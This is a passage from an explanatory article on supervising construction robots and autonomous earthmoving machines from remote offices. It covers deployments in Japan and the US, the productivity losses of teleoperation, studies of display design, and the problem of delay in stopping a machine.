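# Remote supervision of construction robots and AI systems from an office

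## How construction work is supervised from an office

In remote supervision of construction, a person away from the site oversees its machines, workers or finished work and can still intervene. This remote supervisor usually sits in an office or control room, in front of screens that show camera pictures, machine positions and software alerts. The site may be a few hundred metres away or on another continent. Most remote machine work so far has been earthmoving, which means digging, hauling, spreading and compacting soil and rock with excavators (called backhoes in Japan), dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers.

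Contractors supervise work remotely because they want to keep people out of dangerous areas, manage with fewer skilled operators, and stop sending staff to distant sites for months. The drawback is that the supervisor depends on equipment for all information about the site and for nearly every action taken there. How much this matters depends on the supervisor's role.

### Driving, supervising and watching

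Teleoperation means driving a machine's movements continuously from a distance. An operator in an office works levers to move the boom on site, and the work stops when the operator stops. In November 2025 Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) invited officials and journalists to its Tokyo headquarters to watch operators drive one backhoe at an earthquake repair site on the Noto Peninsula and another in Osaka Prefecture. The remote-control device attaches to the machine's ordinary levers, according to MLIT's *遠隔施工の取組について*, a March 2026 briefing on remote construction. An ordinary excavator can therefore be converted for teleoperation.

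In supervised autonomy, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person sets the task, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The person need not be far away, although news reports often treat "autonomous" and "remote" as the same thing. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, describes a kit that turns an existing excavator into an autonomous trench digger. The kit can work fully autonomously or with a human supervising from the cab, and one of its four components is a remote monitoring service. Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026) reports that a visitor to a Las Vegas trade fair in March 2026 used a tablet to direct a 13-ton excavator to dig a trench.

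In remote monitoring, someone in an office watches workers, progress or completed work but controls no machines, and can intervene only by calling somebody on site. On Japanese public works, for example, the client's inspector can attend a check by video link instead of travelling. Monitoring live site data is a broader form of this. Contractors used such data on 111 ministry projects in fiscal 2025, up from 45 the year before, according to MLIT's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026), the annual results of the ministry's construction automation programme. On one road-paving job, a display of truck positions let the contractor cut the staff coordinating deliveries from two people to one, and daily phone calls from ten to none. For safety, however, monitoring is weaker than it looks, because someone who sees a man step behind a reversing truck still has to reach a person who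 can stop the truck.

Real sites mix remote control and automation. On a beach restoration job in Komatsu, on Japan's west coast, the regional contractor Yoshimitsu-gumi used a remotely driven backhoe to load material into a crawler dump carrier, which hauled and tipped it automatically.

### One worker, one machine, seven steps

Suppose a surveyor on foot walks towards a bulldozer that is spreading fill with nobody aboard. For the supervisor in the office to prevent a collision, all of the following has to happen:

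1. A sensor registers the surveyor. It may be a camera or a laser scanner, on the machine or on a mast, and it works only if the surveyor is within range and no spoil heap stands in between.
2. The connection carries the data to the office by radio, mobile network or cable. This takes time. The delay between an event on site and its appearance on the screen is called latency, and the same word covers the delay between a command and the machine's response.
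3. Software processes the data. It may outline the surveyor in red, raise an alert, or push this camera's picture to the front. From here on the supervisor has an AI-mediated view: a picture of the site that software has selected, labelled, summarised or reconstructed.
4. The screen displays the result, probably next to the pictures from several other machines.
5. The supervisor notices it, works out what it means and decides what to do.
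6. The supervisor sends a command, such as a stop, back over the connection.
7. The machine receives the command, and its brakes and hydraulics bring it to rest some distance further on.

At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, the surveyor covers about four metres during a three-second loop, and the bulldozer is moving too.

The steps run in series, so a failure at any one of them can make the others ineffective. The mining industry has used driverless machines for longer than construction has. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper from that industry, lists sensor limitations, disrupted communications, software shortcomings, over-trust, workload, loss of situation awareness and input errors as failure modes. These match the steps in the loop almost one for one. According to the paper, existing guidelines for autonomous mining equipment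 do not adequately address how people and technology fit together.

Many autonomous machines also have a second, much shorter loop that runs entirely on the machine. At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the driverless machines measure their surroundings, detect people and obstacles, and stop and restart automatically, according to *A4CSEL*, a page by the builders, Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture. Where such a loop works, the office provides backup protection for a surveyor on foot, and the supervisor mainly handles problems the machine cannot resolve. If a teleoperated machine has no on-board detection, the surveyor's safety depends on the remote operator or somebody standing nearby.

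### What the supervisor has to understand

Step five is the hardest to engineer because it happens in someone's head. The usual terms for it come from the theory of situation awareness that Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, set out in 1995. She distinguished three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

In the surveyor example, perception means that the supervisor sees a person in an orange vest about 15 metres behind the bulldozer. Comprehension means realising that the person is heading for a survey stake inside the exclusion zone, the area people may not enter while machines operate there without anyone on board. Projection means predicting that the bulldozer will finish its pass in about ten seconds and then reverse over the stake.

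A supervisor can have the first level, perception, without the others. For example, they may see an orange vest clearly but wrongly assume it belongs to a worker who is leaving. So the fact that a camera showed a hazard is weak evidence that a remote supervisor could have prevented an accident.

A supervisor on foot can observe much of a site without cameras or sensors. She can step aside to see around a spoil heap, hear an engine change note, feel the ground tremble, and notice that the surveyor is on the phone. She probably knows who he is and why he is there. She can also intervene without using the machine's control system, by catching his eye, shouting, waving the machine to a halt, or walking over. A remote supervisor can do some of this where good cameras and a loudspeaker are installed, but she cannot grab a colleague's arm.

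In some ways, a supervisor can see more from an office than on site. A control room can display the state of every machine on a dam at once, along with how far each is behind schedule.

On a check-dam project in the Yoshino River basin, the Japanese contractor Himeno-gumi set aside 2,000 of 8,000 cubic metres of earthwork for a remotely driven backhoe and crawler dump carrier. MLIT reports that the company also kept one watcher on site for each machine at all times, in case the remote controls malfunctioned.

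### Kajima: a dam run from Odawara

The most thoroughly described deployment is that of Kajima, one of Japan's largest contractors, at Naruse in Akita Prefecture. *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション*, by Kajima employees 出石 and 浜本 (2024), explains how the company's automation system divides the work.

A planning program first breaks the job into small repeated tasks: a truck fetches a load of cemented sand and gravel, a bulldozer spreads it, and a roller compacts it. The program then searches for the best order to do them in. The search takes roughly ten minutes for a 12-hour plan with about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. A control program assigns the tasks, tracks every machine and flags departures from the plan. A third program turns each task into a path and sends it to the machine. The machine automatically corrects for uneven ground or a load that another machine has tipped slightly out of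 place.

The human controllers therefore do not steer the automated machines. From fiscal 2023, three controllers, whom Kajima calls IT pilots, ran 14 automated bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks at Naruse from a room at the company's test field in Odawara, south-west of Tokyo. They worked in shifts to place material day and night. It is unclear from the account whether all three were on duty at once, so the number of machines each one supervised can't be worked out. Shaping the slopes at the edge of the dam is irregular work and was not automated, so an operator in the same room did it with a teleoperated backhoe.

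Kajima says that the automated work at Naruse had gone without an accident from 2020 to July 2024, and that the site set a national record for material placed in a month, 281,000 cubic metres, in May 2023. The company doesn't give the hours worked or define an accident, so the accident claim is hard to compare with other sites' figures. The production record was set in the second month of the fiscal year in which remote control began, so it is at best evidence for the automation and provides little evidence about the effect of supervising it remotely.

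Kajima then tried a smaller job, a land-development site in the north of Sendai. One person in the Odawara room controlled six machines there, but only two, a bulldozer and a roller, were automated. The other four were dump trucks with drivers, who took instructions from Odawara. A driver can still see, hear and brake, so the supervisor's workload was very different from that of controlling six unmanned machines. Perhaps more interestingly, the supervisor was an employee of the earthworks firm who had taken a short training course. Kajima had previously used its own development staff. The site also used public communication lines to avoid the cost and delay of building a private network.

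### Obayashi and Teleo: distance as a demonstration

Obayashi, another large Japanese contractor, reported a trial in Fukushima Prefecture in October 2022. A backhoe, a carrier dump truck and a bulldozer worked together under a fleet management program to load, haul, spread and compact earth. The trial's single operator sat in a control room 450 metres from the site. Obayashi separately confirmed that command, monitoring and operation also worked from its robotics centre in Osaka Prefecture, about 550 kilometres away. The report's title, *Japan’s Obayashi Successfully Operates Multiple Construction Machines Remotely from 550km Away* (2022), gives only the longer distance.

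The Californian company Teleo sells a retrofit kit for the machine, a command centre for the operator and a wireless network for the site. According to Hitachi Construction Machinery, one operator at Bauma 2025, a trade fair in Munich, controlled three articulated dump trucks on a working site in Florida. Hitachi had picked Teleo as a winner of its start-up competition and hopes to work with it. It does not say how long the session lasted or how many people were standing by in Florida. Like Obayashi's trial, the event shows that the connection can work over a long distance, but not how well the system performs in routine use months into a job.

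### Bedrock: the empty cab

On 17 August 2026, the San Francisco start-up Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that excavators fitted with its equipment were working "fully autonomously" on customers' sites in the United States. It named a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt Construction, a large earthworks site in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a civil works project with Zachry Construction. Obando (2026) reported in the trade article *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* that the cab is now empty.

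In an earlier stage, Bedrock's excavators loaded human-driven trucks on a 130-acre factory site in Phoenix. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* described the project as supervised autonomy. Sundt's project manager told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that the machines made up about 10% of excavator use on the site. The Association for Advancing Automation noted that the system still needed human supervision at that point.

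Much supervision remains after the operator leaves the cab. A site manager sets the plan before the machine starts. Bedrock says its excavator stops automatically when a person comes too close. Kevin Peterson, the company's technology chief, told Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, that the excavator will "call home" when it makes no progress. Such a call is an intervention request, in which a machine signals for a remote person to answer a question, approve an action or take control.

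The best description of who responds when a machine needs help comes from a job advertisement, Bedrock Robotics' *Remote Assistance Lead* (2026), which a job board carried in March. The company wanted someone to watch several excavators in real time from a command station or an approved home office. The duties include clearing faults, driving stuck machines out of trouble by remote control, and handing them back to the software. Applicants needed at least five years' experience operating heavy equipment and had to be comfortable watching screens attentively for long periods. Bedrock planned a team of three operators by the end of 2026 and nine or more by mid-2027.

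The advertisement shows what Bedrock intended five months before the launch, which may differ from what it does now. Peterson's description suggests staff who respond to calls, while the advertisement asks for continuous monitoring. Bedrock did not say in its August announcement how many people watch how many machines. But Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras*, from October 2026, also describes a human in charge who supervises the work and steps in when necessary. It is safest to read "fully autonomous" here as meaning that there is no operator in the cab, and the work is still supervised autonomy by the definitions above.

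In MCJ's podcast interview *Autonomous Construction Sites and AI-Powered Heavy Equipment with Bedrock Robotics*, Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, said the company did not start with teleoperation (remote driving) as a product because it brings latency, dropouts and safety problems. Bedrock later hired for it anyway, as a way to rescue stuck machines, so these problems will occur when something has already gone wrong.

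The scope is also narrower than the announcement suggests. Bedrock advertises a kit that can be installed on a customer's existing excavator within a day, but Peterson told Oitzman that the company has so far deployed only new machines that it outfitted and tested at its own headquarters. Peterson also said the work is rough digging and site clearance ahead of more detailed work.

### How common it is, and why contractors do it

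Japan publishes the clearest official count of projects that use automated or remotely driven construction machines. In fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, automated machines worked on 9 projects of the infrastructure ministry (MLIT), up from 4 the year before, and remotely driven machines worked on 41, up from 21. MLIT released these figures in April 2026. The remote total was 36 in an interim tally in March.

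Both numbers roughly doubled but remain small. They cover only works the ministry itself commissions. They also count projects rather than machines or hours, so a site where remote driving handled a quarter of the digging counts as much as one where it handled all of it. The range of work types is perhaps more informative than the totals. In fiscal 2024 the automated projects were all dams and erosion control, while a year later they included rivers, roads and a stretch of coast. Erosion-control works, typically on unstable mountain slopes, were still the largest group of remote projects, at 19 of 41.

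That concentration reflects the oldest reason for moving people away: danger. Contractors told the ministry about slopes prone to collapse and ground scoured by heavy rain. They also gave reasons that have little to do with the particular site. Operators in an air-conditioned cabin do not get heatstroke, and one firm wanted to practice the remote debris clearing it will have to do after the major earthquake that Japan expects along the Nankai Trough.

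Companies and governments often cite labour shortages. Bedrock cites an estimate that more than 40% of American construction workers will retire within five years, and says that an excavator operator typically needs five years or more to master the machine. When MLIT demonstrated remote driving in Kyiv in October 2025, it argued to Ukrainian officials, among other points, that the war had left the country short of operators and remote work could open the job to people who could not otherwise do it.

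Kajima's staff no longer have to move to Akita for the length of a dam project. 出石 and 浜本 argue that running several sites from one room would also make automation worthwhile on small, short jobs that couldn't justify their own control team.

The safety argument for remote supervision is convincing for the operator, who is no longer in a cab on a failing slope. It is much weaker for the surveyor on foot, who still works next to the machine but no longer has an operator in the cab to watch for people nearby. Kajima reports that running work at Naruse dam from Odawara took the same number of controllers as running it on site, so any labour the project saved came from automation. Working from Odawara saved the controllers the journey to the dam.

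## What cameras and sensors leave out, and which displays help

People in the office mostly see the construction site as video on flat screens, sometimes with sound. In a report to MLIT on a research project that ended in fiscal 2014, the contractor Taisei wrote that operators who watch monitors cannot feel the finer conditions around the machine. According to Taisei, the quality of the work therefore varies a lot with the operator's skill, and urgent or complicated jobs are hard to do remotely.

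Nearly all the measurements concern people who drive one machine remotely, because researchers can time them and count what they hit. Someone monitoring several machines sees similar images but doesn't have to position a bucket, so the findings only partly apply to monitoring.

### The cues that stay on site

The loss of peripheral vision is the easiest to overlook. A person on foot or in a cab notices movement at the edge of sight without looking for it, but a camera shows nothing outside its frame. This makes it harder for a remote operator to judge whether someone is about to walk into an excavator's swing. The back of the machine swings in the opposite direction to the bucket, which the operator is usually watching.

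Remote operators struggle most visibly with the loss of depth. A flat picture has perspective and shadows, but both eyes see the same image, and moving your head doesn't change what is in front of what. Operators therefore find it hard to tell whether a backhoe's bucket is half a metre from a truck's side or touching it. MLIT's technical office for the Kanto region blames the slowness of its remote-controlled backhoes on poor sight of the bucket's position and depth, together with control delay.

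Slope is hard to judge on a screen. The operator's office chair stays level when the machine tilts, and a camera bolted to the cab tilts with it, so the cab looks upright and only the background leans. If the background is bare earth, the lean may not be visible. The operator needs to know the slope to judge whether the machine can swing a full bucket downhill without tipping over.

A roller driver can tell from the vibration when the soil is compacted, because the drum starts to bounce on stiff ground. A falling engine note means the machine is straining against something, perhaps a buried foundation that is not on the drawings. The levers of an ordinary hydraulic excavator pass on little of the digging force, so an experienced operator feels the soil's resistance through the seat, as the cab rocks and the boom slows. This helps the operator distinguish stiff clay from a water pipe.

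Smell rarely matters, but it can reveal hazards that an ordinary camera can't show, such as gas from a broken main, solvent in contaminated ground or overheated hydraulic oil. Any of these is a reason to stop digging and perhaps to clear the area.

Informal talk with the crew is the cue that engineers are least likely to list, and a remote supervisor misses what it reveals unless someone thinks to call. A foreman might mention that someone backfilled the trench beside the haul road only yesterday, which means the ground may not carry a loaded truck, or that the surveyor will be back after lunch, which means a person may be inside the exclusion zone.

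Sensors can replace several of these cues, and some work better than human senses. An inclinometer measures a slope more accurately than a person can feel it, and a gas detector reacts to gases that have no smell. But each reading usually appears as one more number on a screen, so an operator in the office has to look away from the bucket to check a tilt that she would have felt on site.

Remote operators can also watch their machines directly instead of through cameras. When MLIT officials visited the contractor Imai Komuten in northern Nagano in June 2026, they learned that its operators had done this while driving machines on a debris-flow torrent, from a spot the debris could not reach. This keeps natural vision and some of the sound, but operators must stay within sight of the work.

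### How much slower remote operation is

In Japan, remote operation is said to reduce output by 40 to 50% compared with working from the cab. This is roughly right for digging, but the figure comes from a few tests whose results disagree.

Contractors have driven machines remotely since the early 1990s, when they began clearing volcanic debris at Mount Unzen. But in 2014 researchers at the Public Works Research Institute (PWRI), a Japanese government laboratory, wrote that estimates of efficiency had so far been based on experience rather than measurement. The measured figure most likely comes from an experiment by their colleagues Moteki and Fujino (2013), in *無人化施工における作業効率の実態*. They timed work cycles on the institute's test field, both from the cab and remotely, with three kinds of operator: novices with less than a year's experience, operators with more than five years, and operators who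 also had more than five years of remote work. According to a symposium paper on the experiment, the machine was an excavator with a 0.5 cubic metre bucket, and the remote system followed the design in use at Unzen.

PWRI then tried to make such tests comparable. It explained in 2015 that a real site changes as the work proceeds, so no two operators face the same heap. It therefore designed a standard digging task that anyone could set up and repeat.

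*Technology of Unmanned Construction System in Japan*, a review by Chayama, Fujioka and colleagues (2014), gives full figures for a test in which a medium-sized excavator dug the ground in front of it, turned 90 degrees and dumped the soil. The site was flat, with good visibility. The operator moved 55.7 and 52.3 cubic metres an hour in two runs from the cab, and 33.5 and 22.1 in two runs by remote control, an average loss of about 49%. The better remote run lost a little over a third of the cab output and the worse one nearly 60%, and two runs are too few to show which is typical. In the remote runs, a portable robot with artificial rubber muscles sat in the cab and pulled the levers. The robot may have caused some of the loss, so a machine with built-in remote control might do better.

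Other Japanese estimates are both higher and lower. MLIT's Kanto office estimates that remotely operated backhoes are about 60 to 70% as efficient as those operated from the cab. Ryuya Sato's 2020 thesis at Waseda University, on displays suited to human perception, puts the figure at less than half. A contractor planning a job would be wise to assume a loss of a third to more than half, then time its own crew.

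Chayama and colleagues cite an earlier source in which vision accounts for 29% of the work rate lost in remote operation, the largest single share, and camera placement accounts for 44% of that share. On those numbers, a machine working at half its normal rate would reach only about 65% of that rate if the operator could see perfectly. The breakdown is shaky, because PWRI stated in 2022 that nobody had yet tested the causes of the loss quantitatively, and set out to do so with a real machine. It is still a useful warning against expecting a camera upgrade to close the gap.

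The penalty can be far larger for robots that handle tools. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, on an active construction site. A seated operator saw through a stereo camera that turned with her head, moved the robot's arms by moving her own, and used foot pedals to make it walk. The robot took 72 seconds on average to pick up a stray hand tool and carry it about four metres to a bin, compared with 4 seconds for a person. Rolling paint over a sheet of paper took it 149 seconds, compared with 47 for a person. The robot completed every tool run and 80% of the painting runs.

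Those ratios, about 18 and 3, are not comparable with the excavator figures, because a remote excavator operator still controls the same machine, whereas here a robot replaces a human body. Only two people took part, and the one who was new to headsets was slower at both tasks. Much of the extra time on the tool run went into walking and repositioning, which is why it slowed down more than painting did, according to the paper.

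### Inspecting a site through a lens

Looking for hazards is a different job from moving soil. It should be judged by whether a person in the office finds the hazards they would have found on site, since speed is a poor measure of it.

*Usability Assessment of Drone Technology as Safety Inspection Tools* (Irizarry and colleagues, 2012) was an early attempt to compare the two. Participants counted hard hats in a simulated inspection, either in plain view or on a mobile device. With a large tablet screen, they counted about as accurately as in plain view. This is encouraging, but the task took place in a laboratory and tested only perception, the first of Endsley's three levels. A safety manager also has to recognize when a worker in a hard hat has clipped his harness to a pipe that won't hold him, and accurate hat counts are little evidence that she could do so on a tablet.

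Japan's remote site attendance is a similar but larger experiment, intended for inspecting the work rather than for safety. An employee of the contractor wears or carries a camera, and the client's official watches from the office and talks to the employee while checking materials or a stage of the work. This can work well when both sides know in advance what needs checking, such as whether the reinforcing bars have the specified spacing. The employee holds a tape against the bars and the official reads it.

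Video inspection works less well for problems nobody has anticipated. An official who visits the site chooses where to look and may notice a cracked kerb on the way to the bars. On video, she sees only where the employee points the camera, and he works for the company under inspection. Even an honest employee will walk past things that seem normal to him, and she needs some reason to ask him to turn round.

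A 360-degree image lets a supervisor choose where to look after it is taken, but she still can't see behind a scaffold. A still image also doesn't show movement or anything that has changed since it was taken, so it is better for checking guardrails than for checking whether people are standing under a load.

Remote inspection may well be the better method for measuring quantities. *Research and Development of Construction Technology in Social Cooperation Program* (Chikushi, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to estimate how much soil has moved by comparing a new three-dimensional map with an older one made from drone pictures. No inspector could judge such a volume by eye. Remote attendance and drones are therefore easier to defend for measuring something already identified than for noticing it in the first place.

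### One screen, several views or a headset

The obvious ways to provide the depth and surroundings missing from a single picture are to add cameras or give the operator a headset. *Divergent effects of visual interfaces on teleoperation for challenging jobsite environments* (Chae, Gupta and Ham, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of the two in construction, but its experiment took place entirely in a simulator.

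The 33 participants were undergraduate and graduate students in construction-related subjects. Twenty-three had less than a year's industry experience, six had one to three years and four had more. Each drove a virtual excavator on a demolition site, picking up debris, swinging past obstacles to a dumpster, unloading, returning and repeating the cycle. They had to finish within seven minutes.

Each operator used three displays, in random order. The first was a screen showing the view from the cab. The second added a side view, to show the gap between bucket and debris, and an overhead view, to show the obstacles. The third was a headset that showed only the cab view but let the operator look around by turning her head.

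They did all this on two sites, one flat and one sloped at about 30 degrees. The obstacles were also closer on the sloped site, where the two main pillars stood under nine metres from the machine instead of roughly ten and twelve. The condition labelled "slope" in the results therefore combines the slope with tighter space.

On the slope, participants averaged 1.91 collisions per run with the single view, 1.18 with several views and 0.58 with the headset. Only the headset's reduction was statistically significant. Several views may also reduce collisions, since a sample of 33 can easily miss an effect of that size, but this experiment is not strong evidence that they do.

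With several views, participants on the slope did move significantly more debris than with one, and they finished significantly sooner, in 3.69 minutes on average. The headset also significantly improved both measures, with an average time of 3.25 minutes. These results support buying extra cameras to increase output, but the safety benefit is unproven.

On flat ground, collisions, time and output did not differ significantly between the displays. Collisions were rare with all of them, at about 0.15 per run with one view, 0.27 with several and 0.06 with the headset. Even there, participants reported a lower workload with the headset. Adding views seems to help little on an easy site, and several participants complained that the extra pictures distracted them.

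When working on the slope with several views, the ten people with at least a year in the industry moved more debris than the rest. Experience made no significant difference to output with the other displays. Combining a side view with an overhead one may take some familiarity with sites, but the evidence is thin because the experienced group had only ten people, none of them selected as professional excavator operators.

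The headset's advantage may come from the depth it gave, from letting people turn their heads, or both, and the experiment can't separate the two. The headset also made some participants unwell. On a scale where one means slight and three means severe, general discomfort averaged 0.53 on flat ground and 0.97 on the slope. These averages are mild, but they came after only a few minutes of use, and a shift lasts hours. Chae and colleagues found that the participants who felt sick on the slope had spent more of the obstacle-avoidance task scanning the surroundings, which is what a safety trainer would tell them to do.

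They trace the sickness to a mismatch between what the operator sees and what the operator feels. When the machine swings on a slope, its arm moves level across the operator's view while the ground behind it slides past at an angle. The operator is sitting still in a level chair and feels neither movement.

Another reason for PWRI's interest in headsets is that they fit in a bag. 橋本, 山内 and 新田 point out in *無人化施工へのHMDの活用について* that a conventional control room needs many displays and computers, and that damaged roads delay their delivery after a disaster. A supervisor who watches several machines from a permanent office doesn't need that portability, and a headset blocks the view of the desk, the phone and the other screens.

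### Cognitive tunnelling

An extra view helps only if the operator looks at it. Cognitive tunnelling means fixing attention on one view, or one part of it, and missing what the others show. For example, an operator trying to scoop the last debris from an awkward corner may stare at the side view and miss the boom nearing a pillar in the overhead view.

Having several views can also cause problems. Participants in the simulator found constantly shifting between views mentally demanding. "Forward" points in different directions in the cab view and the overhead view, so operators have to reorient themselves each time they switch, and someone who glances quickly between the two may take in neither. Chae and colleagues looked for signs of this in the eye-tracking data. On flat ground, participants returned their gaze to the same places more often in the cases that ended in a collision. On the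 slope, where most of the collisions happened, none of the study's eye-movement measures differed between collisions and clean passes. Distraction is therefore a plausible explanation for some of the collisions, but it remains unproven for most of them.

One proposal is to guide operators' attention, for example by highlighting the screen that matters at each moment. This does not help every operator. The simulator results suggest this is because operators rely on different main views and tend to stick with them, so a prompt that suits one operator's habits can interrupt another's. Many kept returning to the cab view, even when they couldn't see debris from there, because it felt like sitting in the machine.

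Prompts can also make tunnelling worse. If a highlight draws attention to one screen, the others get less of it, and the software can highlight only dangers that its designers anticipated. A prompt can briefly draw the operator's eyes to a screen but cannot make the operator work out what is there, and a glance may not be enough. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer looks at the view meant for avoiding danger were associated with fewer collisions.

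Practice seems to reduce how often operators switch back and forth between screens. On the slope, participants switched less in their second cycle than in their first, both when picking up debris and when avoiding obstacles. This happened within minutes, which suggests that operators should have time to get used to a fixed screen layout before guidance is added. It also suggests that the screens shouldn't be rearranged with every software update.

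An earlier PWRI paper by Nishiyama, Moteki and colleagues, *Research on the Comparison of Operator Viewpoints Between Manned and Remote Control*, compared where operators look in the cab and at the remote controls. It lists fatigue among the problems of remote operation, so a layout that an operator can manage for seven minutes may be too tiring for an afternoon.

### Views from above and cameras that aim themselves

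A designer can merge camera pictures instead of adding more. Traditionally, a remote excavator was shown from outside by a camera on a second vehicle parked nearby. This gave a good sense of distance, but the second vehicle cost money, needed its own skilled driver and often had nowhere to park on rubble-covered ground.

Chayama and colleagues describe a replacement that uses only cameras on the excavator. Four fish-eye cameras, each covering 180 degrees, face the front, back, left and right. Software straightens the curved images, transforms each one to look as if it were taken from directly overhead, and stitches the four together. Engineers calibrate the system by laying square patterns on the ground around the machine and adjusting the picture until the patterns look square. In tests with skilled remote operators, the overhead view made the excavator easier to handle, particularly when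 travelling. The review gives no figures for the improvement.

The method is calibrated for flat ground, so anything that stands up from the ground, including a person, appears stretched and displaced. The excavator in the middle of the picture is a photograph prepared in advance. An operator can use such a view to steer between obstacles but shouldn't use it to judge where the bucket is.

Chikushi and colleagues worked on a version that measures the surroundings with a laser scanner and projects the camera images onto a three-dimensional surface, so the operator can view the machine from any angle. Their indoor version assumes that walls are vertical, which is more likely to hold in a corridor than on a building site. They prefer one combined picture because they think several separate camera images can make the work less effective.

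They also automated the external camera. On Japanese remote sites, one worker drives the machine while another aims this camera, and the camera operator doesn't always show what the driver needs to see. The researchers recorded the video and the driver's gaze and spoken requests on a real site, then derived rules for what the picture should contain during embankment work. A program that turned, tilted and zoomed the camera by those rules gave working times and visibility equivalent to those with a human camera operator.

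An equivalent result is good if the aim is to free a worker, since the operator gets the same picture with one person fewer. However, the program's rules cover only one kind of work. A human camera operator can decide to follow a stranger who walks into the corner of the frame, but a program that frames the bucket and the slope will do so only if someone has written a rule for it.

Some jobs require many cameras. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, radiation kept people away from the reactor building, so operators ran eight machines there from 500 metres away. Their network had about 120 pieces of camera equipment. For the large cranes, cameras showed the load from two directions, as well as the winch, the instruments in the cab and the surroundings.

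### Sound, vibration and touch

The Fukushima cranes also had a sound link from the cab. Sound is the cheapest of the lost cues to restore because it needs only a microphone and a speaker, and unlike another screen, it lets the operator notice a change while looking elsewhere. This is straightforward with one machine, but a supervisor with six would hear six engines at once and would need some way to tell which one sounded different.

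Remote operators need a moving seat to feel an excavator's vibration and tilt. On an erosion-control project near Hiroshima, the contractor Miyagawa Kogyo has installed a small office cockpit that reproduces both and can switch between several sites. A 2026 presentation to MLIT describes digging with the cockpit as the start of a field trial. In principle, a tilting seat would reduce the mismatch between seen and felt motion that made some headset users sick, but it could make the mismatch worse if the seat and the image don't move closely together.

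The usual proposal for conveying soil resistance is force feedback, in which motors in the control lever push back when the bucket meets something hard. *Research on Improving Work Efficiency of Unmanned Construction* (Moteki, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2016) argues that remote controls need force feedback as well as appropriate pictures. Jud, Kerscher and colleagues (2021), in *HEAP*, built the parts for it into a 12-tonne walking excavator at ETH Zurich. Pressure sensors estimate the force in each hydraulic cylinder 100 times a second, and a motorised lever can turn that force into resistance against the hand. *HEAP* presents force feedback as something this mechanism makes possible, but does not measure whether operators dig better with it.

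An operator may have no sense of touch even when the robot has touch sensors. The system recorded signals from sensors in the humanoid's hands as training data for future software, but relaying touch to the operator was left for future work. Most painting failures came from a poor or slipping grip on the roller, which a person holding it could feel and correct without thinking.

Designers can also leave the touching to the machine. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, tried this with a two-armed robot that drilled into concrete, placed a bracket and drove screws in a laboratory mock-up of a façade. Ten novices worked in two modes. In the first, they steered the arms themselves through a headset and hand controllers. In shared control, they chose the target and brought the arm near it, and the robot took over the precise parts.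 A third mode ran automatically with preset targets. Each percentage comes from 100 trials:

| Task | Steered by a person | Shared control | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Driving a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

Commands reached the robot in about 45 milliseconds, so delay was not the main problem. The novices lacked the information about angle, force and jams that a worker with a hand drill gets by feel and sound. Even when they succeeded, their holes leaned an average of 15 degrees from the perpendicular. Shared control, in which the robot measured the wall's surface with a depth camera and turned the drill square to it, cut this to about two degrees. In fully automatic drilling, the robot also pressed with a constant force and treated a high motor current lasting more than two seconds as a jam.

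The very low scores for brackets and screws are weaker evidence about remote work in general. The researchers deliberately put the parts behind the concrete plate so that the arm had to flip over in a space the operator could barely see, and the novices had only a short practice session. Skilled operators would presumably do better.

Fully automatic drilling was more vulnerable to a poor view than shared control. When the researchers covered half of the relevant view, automatic drilling fell from 96% to 56%, and with three-quarters covered it fell to 33%. Shared control fell only from 82% to 77% and 73%, because the operator could reinterpret the picture and correct the aim. Automatic drilling also fell below shared control in dim light. The researchers did not repeat the pure steering mode under these conditions. For drilling at least, the results favour letting the robot make judgements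 that depend on touch and fine alignment, while a person interprets poor images.

A driver on site would test soft ground with a boot. A remote operator may be able to judge it without touch or a lever that pushes back. Chikushi and colleagues are developing a method that photographs the soil in several bands of light, estimates its type and water content, and calculates whether a machine can cross it without sinking.

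### Site models and the age of their data

A three-dimensional model of the site can restore an overview that no single camera gives. The supervisor can see the haul road, the excavation and every machine together, and turn the model to look behind a spoil heap. Chikushi and colleagues build such maps by combining drone pictures with motion data from sensors on the ground machines, so that the map has a true scale and shows slopes. They also developed a display that simulates a machine driving along the operator's chosen route and shows the probability that it will tip over, which conveys the danger of a slope more directly than any camera angle.

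A site model looks equally sharp whether it is ten seconds or ten hours old, so a supervisor may not notice that earthmoving has made it outdated. If a drone maps the site at seven in the morning and an excavator removes a bank at ten, the model still shows the bank at eleven, and the tipping forecast for a route along its edge is based on ground that no longer exists. Updating only the area where machines have been working solves part of this problem, but the model then contains patches of different ages side by side.

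A display should show when each part of the model was last measured, such as by fading or tinting older parts, and put a time beside every machine's position. When a position stops updating, the symbol should change visibly, because a machine that has lost its connection otherwise looks just like a parked one. This advice rests more on reasoning than on trials with supervisors. Live video also needs a clock, because the picture is always slightly delayed and a frozen image of an empty haul road looks the same as a live one.

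## Delay, lost connections and the time left to stop a machine

A machine keeps moving while video travels to the office and a stop command travels back. The distance it covers before it stops largely determines which accidents a remote supervisor can prevent.

### How far the machine travels

Take the surveyor on foot again, with the unmanned bulldozer now moving towards him. Every step between the camera and the brakes adds a delay, and the distance *d* that the bulldozer covers before standstill is:

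*d* = *v* × (sum of delays) + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the machine's speed and *a* is its braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the machine travels at speed *v* before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it travels while braking.

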